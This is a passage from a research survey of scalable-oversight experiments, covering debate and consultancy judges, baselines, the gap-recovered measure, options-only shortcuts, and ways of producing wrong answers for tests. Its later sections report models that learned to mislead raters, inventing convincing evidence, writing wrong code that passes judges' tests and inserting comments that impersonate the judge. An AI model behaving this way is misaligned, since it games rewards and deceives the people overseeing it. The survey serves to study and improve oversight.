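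After training on pairs of good and bad responses, Llama 3 8B chose "none of the above" correctly 57.7% of the time, up from 28.5%. But on questions where "none of the above" was a wrong option, its accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7%. The original 64.1% was partly inflated because the untrained model tended to avoid "none of the above" whatever the question, so it was effectively choosing among three options instead of four. Training removed some of this bias and, with it, that advantage.

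Models that reason at length before answering do better when the correct option is removed. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct answer to 68 medical questions with "none of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was now correct. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.8% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and from 80.9% to 42.6% for Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model. With so few questions, the exact size of each drop is uncertain, but such a large difference between the two drops is unlikely to be noise.

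### Newer models

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, tested more recent models on ten-option math questions. They removed the correct option and told the models to abstain if no listed option was valid. Correct answers earned 4 points, wrong answers lost 1, and abstentions scored 0. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model answered correctly in every repeated run when the correct option was present, so a wrong choice there is not simply because the model couldn't solve the question.

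| Model and questions | Accuracy with the correct option present | Chose an invalid option after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.0-Flash, math | 96.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5, math | 98.3% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, math | 97.5% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, math | 96.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, math | 78.1% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, mixed subjects | 94.0% | 42.2% |

When the best models can solve a problem themselves, they now reject a list with no correct answer about nine times out of ten. GPT-5-mini's result on mixed subjects suggests that this ability is much weaker outside mathematics, although the two sets of questions also differ in other ways, including the number of options. An overseer will often face problems it can't solve, so its failure rate could easily be higher than any of these models' failure rates.

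The plausibility of the wrong options also makes a large difference. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) tested three "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The probabilities have to add up to 100%, which builds in the assumption that at least one option is right. When no option was correct, the models gave their top choice an average probability of 49–87%, depending on the model and the task.

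When Munot added "none of the above", the models chose it for 93–100% of lists of random options. They chose it for 79–88% of lists from a question-answering dataset, where the options were passages that resembled the relevant ones. On European human rights cases in which the court had found no violation of any listed article, they chose it only 7–37% of the time. One of the models, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, could also refuse to answer, and it refused nearly half the lists of random options but seldom refused the others. These models are good at noticing that a list has nothing to do with the question, but much worse at rejecting a list of relevant options that are all wrong, which is closer to what an overseer has to do.

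### Letting the judge answer "neither"

Letting the judge reject both answers doesn't seem to be a sufficient remedy on its own. Elasky and colleagues recommend that judges be free to find both speakers unsupported, but the judges in the February experiment and the models that Kim and Jung tested already had that freedom.

A "neither" option also changes what the judge's score means. Adding "neither" lowers the score for random guessing from 50% to 33%, and adding "both" as well lowers it to 25%. But a judge can now beat random guessing without reading anything, by always giving the most common answer. In the February code tasks, always answering "both right" would have been correct in 82% of rounds. With Qwen3-8B's solutions to the ARC-AGI puzzles, it would have been correct in only 6%.

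The judge can still reach "neither" by finding a flaw in each answer, without knowing what a correct one would look like. Exam writers worry about this because a student can get credit for "none of the above" without knowing the subject. It isn't a problem for oversight, because someone who correctly rejects two bad programs has done what oversight requires.

Setting the judge's prior is harder when both answers can be wrong. In a two-answer experiment, the experimenter can arrange for each answer to be right half the time, so the judge can start from 50% for each. If both can be wrong, the starting point depends on how often the models fail. Suppose a judge hears an argument for A that is twice as likely to come up if A is right as if A is wrong. Starting from 50%, the judge should now give A a 67% chance of being right. Starting from 20%, the judge should raise A only to 33% and still reject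 it. An experimenter can measure the failure rate on tasks that have a test suite, but on other tasks the failure rate is part of what the overseer is trying to find out. A judge who has practiced on a mix with few both-wrong cases will probably start out too trusting.

The experimenter also has to decide how much a wrong acceptance should cost. If the judge gains *a* points for accepting a right answer, loses *c* for accepting a wrong one and scores 0 for rejecting, then accepting is worthwhile only when

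P(the answer is right) > *c* / (*a* + *c*)

Under Kim and Jung's main scoring, the threshold for picking an option is a 1/5 chance that it is valid. A model that gave its favorite option a 25% chance should therefore have picked it, so some of the invalid choices may have been sensible gambles. For a judge to require 90% confidence, the penalty for a wrong acceptance would have to be nine times the reward for a right one.

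The models showed little sign of doing this calculation. Kim and Jung varied the penalty from half a point to two points, which moves the threshold from 11% to 33%, but GPT-5-mini's rate of invalid choices stayed at about 13%. The wording of the instructions mattered far more. When the prompt mentioned only the penalty, GPT-5-mini chose an invalid option 23.5% of the time and Gemini-3.0-Flash 31.2%. Telling the models that there might be no valid option lowered these rates to 12.8% and 9.1%. So telling a model judge that both answers may be wrong looks more useful than telling it about a penalty for missing such cases. Training with real penalties might work better than describing them, though Tam and colleagues' results suggest that it could also make the judge reject good answers.

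It would also help to separate "neither answer is right" from "I can't tell," which a single "abstain" button combines. If the judge thinks neither answer is right, someone should write a new one, but if the judge can't tell, someone better informed should look.

Allowing "neither" and "both" also changes the speakers' incentives. When exactly one side can win, damaging the opponent's answer is as good as defending your own, but a speaker gains nothing by exposing the other's mistakes if the judge marks each solution separately. In a follow-up post, *When Does Debate Help a Weak Judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal give this as their reason for abandoning debates between two proposers. They now favor a proposer and a critic who may agree, and they describe a reward rule for training them. The speakers win or lose points when they disagree and normally get nothing when they agree, but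 both lose points if they agree on a wrong answer. That would give the critic a reason to look for errors even in an answer it is inclined to endorse. However, applying the penalty requires knowing that the answer was wrong, and on a task without a test suite, the judge has to determine that.

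## Baselines: guessing, blind judges and answers that merely look right

Showing the judge two answers gives the experimenter a known score for guessing. If the experimenter shuffles the order, a judge who ignores the content of the answers will be right half the time, whether they flip a coin or always pick the first one. The experimenter can also easily calculate how far luck could move the score. With 100 independent verdicts, a judge who guesses has about a 3% chance of getting 60 or more right.

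Judges can usually do better than random guessing because the question and the answers carry some information. Experimenters measure how much by using a blind judge, who lacks something the task needs. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people who saw neither the story nor any arguments still got 60% right. People who judged debates scored 38 points above chance, so about ten of those points needed no debate. The experimenters also used a blind model judge to check that the model hadn't already learned the stories in training.

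When a task has no hidden text, a judge without arguments has the same information as the speakers, so its score shows what it can do alone. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, included this baseline in tests on nine tasks, six of them with no hidden text. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. Compared with unaided judging, however, debate on text-only tasks with nothing hidden helped GPT-3.5 a little, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. Kenton and colleagues think consultancy is probably a weak baseline, and if it had been the only one, debate would have appeared to help on every type of task.

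### Performance gap recovered

A gain of ten points means more if only twelve were available. Performance gap recovered takes this into account by comparing the gain with the distance to a ceiling:

gap recovered = (procedure − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The result is 0% if the procedure matches the baseline, 100% if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than the baseline. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) credits the measure to Burns and colleagues, who introduced it to study how well strong models learn from weaker ones.

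Khan and colleagues' model judges were right 76% of the time under debate and 92.5% of the time with the full story. The blind model judge was right 48% of the time, no better than the 50% expected from guessing, so the choice of baseline hardly matters here. Debate closed 63% of the gap between the blind judge and judges with the full story (28 of 44.5 points), or 61% if the gap is measured from guessing (26 of 42.5 points).

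It matters much more in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, whose judges gave a verdict both before and after reading a debate. The last two columns of this table use 100% as the ceiling because nobody measured the actual ceiling.

| Judge | Before | After | Gap recovered, from 50% | Gap recovered, from the judge's own starting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 15% | 28% |
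| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 81% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 58% | −43% |

With 50% as the baseline, debate seems to have recovered more than half the gap for Claude Sonnet 4, but the model was more accurate before it read the debates than afterward. The human judges started below 50%, probably because about half of them held a mistaken belief that made the false statement more attractive, so a 50% baseline understates their improvement.

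The ceiling can matter just as much. Khan and colleagues didn't test people who had read the story. They cite 89% accuracy for earlier readers who answered the hard questions, and expect the true ceiling to be higher for the questions they selected. For human judges, debate recovered 97% of the gap if the ceiling is set at 89%, but 70% if it is set at 100%.

The measure is also unstable when the baseline and the ceiling are close together. In one test in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), a weak model scored 11.4% on math problems and the supposed ceiling was 19.6%. Each extra percentage point of accuracy therefore raised the share of the gap recovered by 12 points. The best method scored 21.8%, recovering 127% of the gap.

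A method can recover a large percentage of the gap between a baseline and a ceiling yet add little accuracy if the gap is small. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that training a model with a critic recovered 45% of the gap on free-form math problems. The same model reached 72.6% accuracy when trained on an AI judge's verdicts without a critic, and 77.3% when trained with the answer key. Training with the critic reached 74.7%, a gain of about two points, which they acknowledge is small in absolute terms.

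### Guessing from the options alone

To test a judge that never sees the question, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct option from the list of options alone. They then scored it on lists it hadn't seen. The last column of the table applies the gap formula with chance as the baseline and 100% as the ceiling, which puts datasets with different numbers of options on one scale.

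| Dataset | Chance | Options only | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag (what happens next in a scene) | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |

TruthfulQA v2 has the same two-answer format as most oversight experiments. A judge that had learned the benchmark's patterns could score 83% on it without knowing the question.

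The original TruthfulQA had more wrong options, and other researchers found that picking the odd one out often gave the right answer. Its makers responded with the two-option version. Two options can't have an odd one out, so the 83% must come from other differences between true and false answers.

Wrong answers written by a language model also seem to contain cues that help identify them as wrong. MMLU-Pro has ten options where MMLU has four, and GPT-4-Turbo wrote the additional wrong ones. The extra options lowered the chance score from 25% to 10%, but the options-only score rose slightly. Such cues are hard to remove. GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up selection from the older dataset HellaSwag, was supposed to be harder to answer from the options alone, but the trained model scored 93% on it and 87% on HellaSwag.

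These scores are lower bounds on how much the options reveal about the correct answer, because a better classifier might find more. With two options, the best possible options-only score is ½ × (1 + *T*), where *T* is the total variation distance between pairs with the correct answer first and pairs with it second. *T* is 0 if the two kinds of pair are statistically identical and 1 if a classifier could always tell them apart. A score of 83% implies that *T* is at least 0.66.

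But a judge in an oversight experiment usually hasn't trained on the dataset. Without this training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, which is above chance but well below 41%.

### Shortcuts and reconstructed questions

A judge can also do well without seeing the question by inferring it from the answer options. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four language models only the options from three datasets and a few solved examples. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the models beat a baseline that always gave the most common answer letter.

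The experimenters checked whether the models had memorized the tests by showing them each question with four identical options or four blank ones. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well, and none did much better than the baseline. They also asked LLaMA 2 to guess the question from the options and then answer the question it had guessed. Among 43 sampled cases in which it picked the right option and its question made sense, the guessed question meant the same as the real one 42% of the time. These models are old, and newer ones may well be better at this.

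A model that can answer without seeing the question may still use the question when it is given. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with pairs of questions that share two options but have different correct answers. For example, "the sun" might answer one question and "the rain" the other. A judge that goes only by the options will choose the same one both times and be right once, so its score is always 50%.

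Balepur and Rudinger built 820 such questions from six existing datasets and tested 12 models. The models ranked in nearly the same order as on the original questions, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.88 or 0.91 depending on the prompt, where 1 means an identical order. They conclude that these models' high rankings don't come mainly from cues in the options. The result is good evidence that no model depends on the cues much more than the others, but weaker evidence about how much the cues raise each score, because the order would also stay the same if all 12 relied on them equally. The design would suit oversight experiments because it limits a judge who sees only the options to 50% accuracy.

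*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model that answers correctly from the options alone has used a shortcut or worked out the question. In one example, the options include Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the can because it is the only option related to drinks. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling, because the other items are hard to recycle. In the test, three models choose from the options alone and then guess the original question, and another model checks the guess. The test counts a shortcut only if the choice is right and the guessed question is wrong.

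Models could answer 83% of TruthfulQA questions from the options alone, but the test classified only 6% as shortcuts. The shortcut rate was 31% for HellaSwag, 34% for GoldenSwag, and about 12% for both MMLU and MMLU-Pro.

The 6% may be too low, because a model could choose an answer by a shallow cue and still guess the question correctly afterwards. Balepur and colleagues also found 47% of the TruthfulQA questions online, so the models may have remembered some of the questions they seemed to work out.

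Which method the judge used makes little difference to an oversight experiment. Either way, the judge found the answer without hearing any arguments, so its success shouldn't be credited to the arguments. Neither method helps much in judging an essay, where there are no options to compare and the judge already knows the question.

### Good and bad priors

A judge's prior is what it believes before it hears any arguments. If the prior is good for some pairs of answers and bad for others, its average accuracy can look like guessing. Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic.

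| General belief | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 91% | 93% | 92% | 75% |
| False | 13% | 8% | 11% | 21% |
| Average | 52% | 51% | 52% | 48% |

Debate moved both groups slightly further in the direction they already leaned, while consultancy moved both towards 50%. If you look only at the averages, neither procedure seems to have done much.

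This also shows how easily a procedure can seem to help judges with a bad prior. Anything that makes them doubt themselves will raise the accuracy of a group that starts at 11%. The same doubt will hurt judges who start out mostly right, so experimenters can detect this effect by scoring the groups separately.

Debate may have done more for Carro and colleagues' human judges than make them doubtful. Their average rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas doubt that affected everyone equally would have moved it towards 50% but not past it. But the evidence is weak, because 57.6% is within sampling error of 50%.

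Comparing final accuracy with a 50% baseline can make a loss look like a gain. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after a debate or a consultancy. Among those with mainstream beliefs, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% with debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% with consultancy. Measured against 50%, consultancy would appear to have raised accuracy by 5.9 points, although it actually lowered accuracy by 7.5 points.

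Even if a debate gain isn't due to priors, it might come from hearing both sides rather than from the speakers answering each other. Double consultancy tests this by having two consultants argue independently for opposite answers. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the researchers who introduced double consultancy found it to be the strongest baseline they tried.

### A baseline for an essay or a plan

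A judge who must accept or reject a single essay has no list of options to guess from, so no fixed score represents pure guessing. Experimenters can choose among several substitute baselines, which control for different things.

The simplest baseline is to accept every output. Its accuracy equals the share of outputs that are right, so it shows how much of a judge's accuracy comes from the outputs being mostly good. It can be hard to beat. In the validation tests for BenchMarker, Balepur and colleagues had models check student exam questions for writing errors that human experts had already labeled. GPT-5 agreed with 87% of the labels, but always answering "not flawed" would have agreed with 93%, because flaws were rare. GPT-5 did detect some real flaws, which its accuracy doesn't show. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.30, compared with 0 for the constant answer.

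For this reason, Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1 instead of accuracy. Macro-F1 scores a judge separately on correct and incorrect outputs and averages the two scores. If 74% of programs are right, a judge who accepts them all has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of 0.43. Both measures require knowing which outputs are right, which is a problem for essays and plans.

Another substitute is to judge by length or polish, which controls for features that a wrong answer can easily have. An experimenter could accept every essay above a certain length, or train a small model to predict the experts' verdicts from the essays without the assignment. The second method is closer to Chandak and colleagues' test but, unlike a word count, it has the same ambiguity, because the model may infer the assignment from the essay and assess the content.

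A baseline like this may stop working once someone trains a model to please the judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model without a critic in 2026, the judge's ratings kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The model had learned, among other things, to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its solutions. A rule based on length or neatness might not have caught these comments.

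When a critic was added in early trials without a word limit, its comments grew much longer and it won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors.

The most informative baseline is probably the bare output, where the judge sees only the task and the answer. It controls for what the judge can see unaided. Elasky and colleagues used it as the second of four steps. The judge model first tried to solve the problem itself, then judged the stronger model's answer alone, then with its author's defense, and finally with both a defense and a critique.

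How often the judge solves the problems itself shows how hard they are, but it is a poor baseline for how well the judge checks answers. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles, while marking answers right or wrong by coin flip would be correct about half the time.

The judge's verdict on the bare output also shows its prior, as a verdict before the debate does in a two-answer experiment. Without any comments, Claude Opus 4.5 rejected too many right answers, while Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-35B accepted too many wrong ones. Debate made all three better judges than the author's defense alone did. For Opus 4.5 the largest change was accepting more right answers, and for the other two it was rejecting more wrong ones. Reporting only the overall gain would hide that debate corrected opposite biases.

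None of these baselines controls for effort. A judge who reads a debate about a plan also spends longer thinking about the plan, and might have found the flaw by rereading it. To control for this, experimenters can give other judges the same amount of time but no help. Carro and colleagues had no such group, but their consultancy judges are a partial substitute, since they also spent three rounds on the topic and didn't improve.

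For model judges, experimenters have mostly equalized other things, such as the number of words the judge reads. Elasky and colleagues doubled the number of consultants on some of their code tasks to match the computation that debate uses, but this didn't close the gap with debate. Doubling the consultants controls for the computation the speakers use, but not for how long the judge thinks. When Kenton and colleagues let their judges reason step by step in 2024, accuracy usually fell or stayed about the same.

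Calculating the gap recovered requires a ceiling as well as a good baseline. Kenton and colleagues could measure a ceiling in 2026 because their math problems had an answer key. For an essay or a plan, the ceiling would have to come from experts, who may disagree. Without a ceiling, an experimenter can report how many more verdicts matched the experts' than when judges saw only the output, but not how much room for improvement was left.

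## Where the wrong answers come from

To test whether a judge rejects bad work, an experimenter needs bad work that looks good. The experimenter also has to be sure that it is bad, because otherwise a judge who accepts it may be right. Fixed-option tasks usually solve both problems, because the question's author also wrote the wrong options.

### Wrong options that come with the question

The wrong options in QuALITY are convincing because Pang and colleagues paid writers to make them so. They hired 22 writers, most with a degree or work experience in literature or teaching, and gave them a bonus for each question that most hurried readers got wrong but unhurried readers got right. They then dropped about 12% of the questions because unhurried readers didn't agree on an answer or found the question unclear. Choosing the option that shares the most words with the passage is right 26.6% of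 the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so word overlap barely helps identify the correct option.

However, the readers only had to confirm that one option was "the most correct". A distractor can therefore be partly true, as long as another option is better. This matters little when the judge chooses between the two options, but a judge who saw only the distractor might reasonably accept it.

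Who picks the distractor also matters. Parrish and colleagues found that judges were slightly less accurate when it was picked by people who had read the whole passage than when it was the option hurried readers had mistakenly chosen. The two methods produced the same distractor for about half the questions.

An easier method is to pair the correct answer with a random wrong option, as Kenton and colleagues did in 2024 with most of their multiple-choice datasets. The result depends on how good the dataset's wrong options are. GPQA, a set of 448 science questions written by experts, has some of the best. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts got only 34% right after spending more than 30 minutes per question with web access, and experts got 65%. GPQA's hardest subset, Diamond, keeps only questions that two independent experts answered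 correctly, which supports the answer key, and that most non-experts got wrong, which shows that the wrong options are plausible.

### Altering a correct answer

If a dataset has no wrong options, an experimenter can make one from the right answer. Kenton and colleagues did this with PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles that come with correct chains of reasoning. They swapped "is" and "is not" throughout the reasoning. This guarantees that the reasoning is wrong, but few people or models would make that mistake on their own. A judge can also catch it by checking a single sentence against the puzzle's premises.

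A language model can write subtler wrong answers, though these often contain cues of their own, as the options-only tests showed. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* (2024) describes a project at New York University that relied on them. Judges who couldn't program saw a short Python function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the function would return. GPT-4 had written the wrong one. The team wanted to test debate with judges who lacked expertise rather than access to a text, just as a human expert might lack the expertise to judge a far more capable AI.

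Five judges took part in two pilots. They could question the speakers and use a search engine, though they seldom searched.

| Questions and speakers | Correct after debate | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Easier questions, GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Harder questions, Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The pilots were too small to compare debate with consultancy, but the high consultancy scores were a bad sign. A consultant with much more expertise should often be able to fool a non-programmer, but none who defended a wrong answer did so in either pilot. The second pilot barely tested this, because its reported averages imply that only two of its ten consultants defended a wrong answer.

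Some of the wrong outputs were unconvincing. One function counted the even and odd palindromes (numbers that read the same backwards) below 12 and returned the two counts in round brackets. The correct output was (4, 6), while the wrong one was [10, 2], in square brackets. The model defending the wrong output claimed that even numbers were more likely to be palindromes, then contradicted itself and called its own answer implausible.

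Another wrong output was much more plausible. Both mistaken verdicts in the first pilot's debates involved a function that appears to convert numbers to another base. The wrong output, 22, is the number 8 written in base 3. But the function subtracts where a normal converter would divide, so it returns 222.

The project stopped mainly because the models argued badly for wrong answers. GPT-4 Turbo stayed vague even when the team prompted it to discuss the code in detail. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the prompt hinted at misleading the judge, and on easy questions it sometimes switched sides and defended the correct answer. It refused less often on harder questions, but the speaker with the correct answer also made more mistakes on them. Giving the speaker with the wrong answer a doctored step-by-step record of the program's run helped only a little.

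The postmortem doesn't treat this as a negative result for debate, because the experiment never had the persuasive dishonest speakers it needed. That seems right. The postmortem recommends training models to argue well for wrong answers. The models in the pilots are now old, but a fixed-option debate still needs both a plausible wrong answer and a speaker who can defend it.

### A model's own failures

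A model usually defends its own mistakes without special prompting, which avoids much of this problem. Kenton and colleagues collected such mistakes on grade-school math problems. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 32 short programs for each problem, ran them, and paired one that gave the right answer with one that didn't. Both programs came from the same model and prompt, so they had a similar style without any editing.

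Natural errors can mislead a judge when they come with an inadequate way to check them. Elasky and colleagues used an AI reviewer to classify the judges' mistakes in their experiment with a proposer and a critic. In 89–100% of the false acceptances on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the judge adopted the proposer's rule and repeated the proposer's worked examples without testing the rule on the rest of the puzzle. In 35–70% of the false acceptances on code, the judge ran only test cases that the proposer or critic had supplied. Nobody has checked the reviewer's classifications against human ones, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

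The faulty code tests showed that natural errors are only as reliable as the tests that identify them. The same group eventually changed the description or tests of 768 of the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench. Elasky and colleagues think such faults are especially harmful in debate, because a critic can get credit for correctly predicting that a sound program will fail the tests.

This problem gets worse as models improve. Suppose faulty tests reject sound programs on 2% of tasks. If a model fails half the tasks, 4% of its apparent failures are really sound programs, but the share rises to 40% for a better model that fails 5% of the tasks.

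Better models also produce fewer wrong answers to use in experiments. In the coding tests reported in *JURIST* (2026), 63.4% of the problems had no wrong program to show a judge because every candidate program passed. The remaining failures come disproportionately from hard problems, so they aren't a representative sample of the work someone would want to oversee.

### Planted errors

When natural errors are scarce, the experimenter can plant some. *Tricky²* (2026) has GPT-5 or a smaller model add exactly one bug from a list of types, record its location, and avoid comments or formatting changes that would reveal it. The paper acknowledges that natural model errors would be more realistic but says that collecting enough of them isn't feasible.

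Planting a good error in a long argument takes more work. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents several collections of flawed solutions for oversight experiments, and an extended version (2025) explains how they were built. For one collection, GPT-4 inserted errors into worked solutions to math and science questions, and people then reviewed and corrected the results. The collection started with 187 questions and ended with 95. The others were dropped for reasons such as mistakes in the original data or unreasonable planted errors. Even then, four of the flawed solutions reached the correct final answer.

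For GPQA Diamond, experts tried to make the flawed solutions convincing to a non-expert with internet access. They revised 165 of GPT-4's 198 drafts. The team also changed the answer options for 19 questions, most often because an expert couldn't write a good deceptive argument for any of the original wrong answers. This suggests that a wrong option can work well in a multiple-choice test but be hard to defend at length.

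Planted errors can each look realistic and still be a poor sample of real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 84% of model-written buggy programs for student work. They also rated them as more plausible than real student programs (4.27 against 3.78 on average), partly because the scale favored a single, recognizable misconception. But faulty conditions and faulty boundaries made up 68% of the model's errors, while 28% of the real programs had errors that fit none of the named categories.

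Bugs that people plant may be unrepresentative too. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) found that models' natural bugs generally differed from human ones, though the models it examined are now old. Experimenters can at least compare planted bugs with natural ones, as *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) did by rating how severe each kind was and how hard it was to find.

The main advantage of planting errors is control. *EngTrace* (2025) tested AI judges on errors that were too rare to find naturally in correct-looking engineering solutions. The experimenters planted 60 wrong digits and 60 conceptual errors, such as a misstated rule with no change to the numbers. They showed each judge the altered step and, separately, the original, and counted an error as caught only if the judge flagged the altered step but not the original. Otherwise, a judge that flagged every step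 would have scored perfectly. The judges labeled at most about a third of the conceptual flaws as errors, or just over half on a looser count.

Planted errors are a good way to learn which kinds of flaw a judge misses, while natural errors give a better estimate of how often the judge will be wrong in practice. Neither kind normally comes from a model that has learned what a particular judge overlooks.

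### Outputs trained to win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model does learn this. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way to train a model on people's ratings. Ratings are expensive, so training normally uses an automatic substitute that predicts them.

For reading comprehension, a small model, Llama 2 7B, picked one of two answers to a QuALITY question and argued for it. Its training used two substitutes for human ratings, one based on verdicts from Khan and colleagues' experiment and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, another small model wrote solutions to problems from APPS, a set of coding challenges. A pilot had shown that people usually checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the training rewarded any program that passed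 the two easiest tests.

People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. On QuALITY, 35 judges had three minutes per question and could see the passage. On APPS, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

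| Task and training signal | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, earlier judges' verdicts | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely made the models more accurate, but judges approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. On QuALITY, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, picked misleading quotations and contradicted itself less. On APPS, wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the judge wrote. Judges spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

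Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It worked well on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but was little better than guessing on their own model. An oversight method that catches planted errors may therefore fail on errors that come from ordinary training.

But researchers dispute whether this training was ordinary. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that bugs in the setup probably caused much of the effect. The training code cut the QuALITY stories so short that the model usually couldn't have worked out the answer, and the automatic rater wasn't given the story. The model could get more reward by sounding convincing but had little chance to learn to answer correctly. Wen's group replied that the flawed rater was intentional, since real judges don't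 have time to check long texts either.

Chandna and colleagues reran the general-preferences version with the full stories, a newer model (Llama 3.1 8B) and better prompts. In the rerun, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They didn't repeat the human trials, and they doubted that similar but milder faults explained most of the programming result. Wen's experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often normal training makes models misleading, but it is still good evidence that people accept more wrong answers when a model has learned to please a rater who can't check them, which is the situation oversight researchers worry about.

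Evidence from newer models is mixed and mostly indirect. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) also trained Llama 3.1 8B, and found that training increased how often it praised its own answers, by 11 percentage points in the ordinary version and 22 in one that reasons before answering. Self-praise is a sign of approval-seeking, but it doesn't show how often people accept the model's wrong answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues that such training makes models indifferent to truth, leading to weasel wording and unverified claims as well as flattery. The training run that Kenton and colleagues reported in 2026 provides more direct evidence, because ratings rose while correctness fell, but its judge was an AI model.

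Experimenters can also deliberately train a model to give convincing wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues cite work by Kirchner and colleagues, who trained a "sneaky" model to do this. Experimenters must be able to tell during training which solutions are wrong, so the method works best on tasks whose answers can be checked. The wrong answers may also exploit one judge's weaknesses without fooling another judge.

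### Three wrong versions of a plan

Essays and plans don't come with wrong options, and every way of making a wrong version has a drawback. A small edit leaves a local flaw in an otherwise sound document. A full rewrite can be wrong throughout, but it will probably also differ in style and length. A plan can also be wrong because it omits something, and then there is no false sentence to find.

Suppose a clinic wants to move 40,000 patient records to a new computer system over a weekend. The clinic must open at 8 a.m. on Monday with complete records, or be able to return to the old system by then. In a sound one-page plan, staff close the old system at 6 p.m. on Friday, back it up and copy 5,000 records an hour. On Sunday, they compare a sample of records and return to the old system if they find too many errors.

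| Wrong version | What is wrong | What it tests | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small edit | Copying runs at 500 records an hour, so it takes 80 hours, but only 62 are available | Whether the judge checks the numbers | Seen beside the sound plan, it differs in one figure |
| Omission | The backup and the steps for returning to the old system are missing | Whether the judge knows what the plan needs | It is shorter |
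| Full rewrite | Both systems stay in use on Monday and staff enter data in either, but nothing combines the entries | Whether the judge can follow the consequences of a different approach | Its style and level of detail differ |

The small edit is easy to make and easy to confirm, but it is much easier to catch when the judge sees both plans and can spot the altered number by comparing them. The omission is wrong only because the clinic requires a way back. Without that requirement, experts might disagree about whether the shorter plan was too risky. The full rewrite is probably closest to a mistake a capable model would make. It is also the hardest to confirm, because someone has to work through what happens when, for example, a nurse records an allergy in one system and a doctor looks in the other.

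A judge who notices the 80 hours may miss the other two problems, so a single score for all three versions would be misleading, because it would depend on how many of each version the experimenter happened to write.

### Checking a wrong answer before using it

The sound and flawed answers should match in length and style. For the clinic, the experimenter could replace the missing steps with harmless detail and have the same model rewrite the sound plan too. Both versions should also get the same amount of editing. GPT-4 drafted both the correct and the flawed solutions in Recchia and colleagues' GPQA collection, but experts revised 165 of the flawed ones and only 45 of the correct ones, so a judge might learn to recognize the editing instead of the errors.

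Independent experts should confirm that the wrong version is wrong and the right one is right, without knowing which is which or how many errors to expect. In another part of *FindTheFlaws*, clinicians assessed GPT-4's answers to 319 medical questions. One clinician agreed with the model 69% of the time at first, and 58% after learning that it did badly on these questions. The other clinicians' agreement didn't change. For 97 of the questions, neither of the two assigned clinicians chose the answer in the key, and Recchia and colleagues set those questions aside as unreliable. The clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, and checking a plan could easily take longer.

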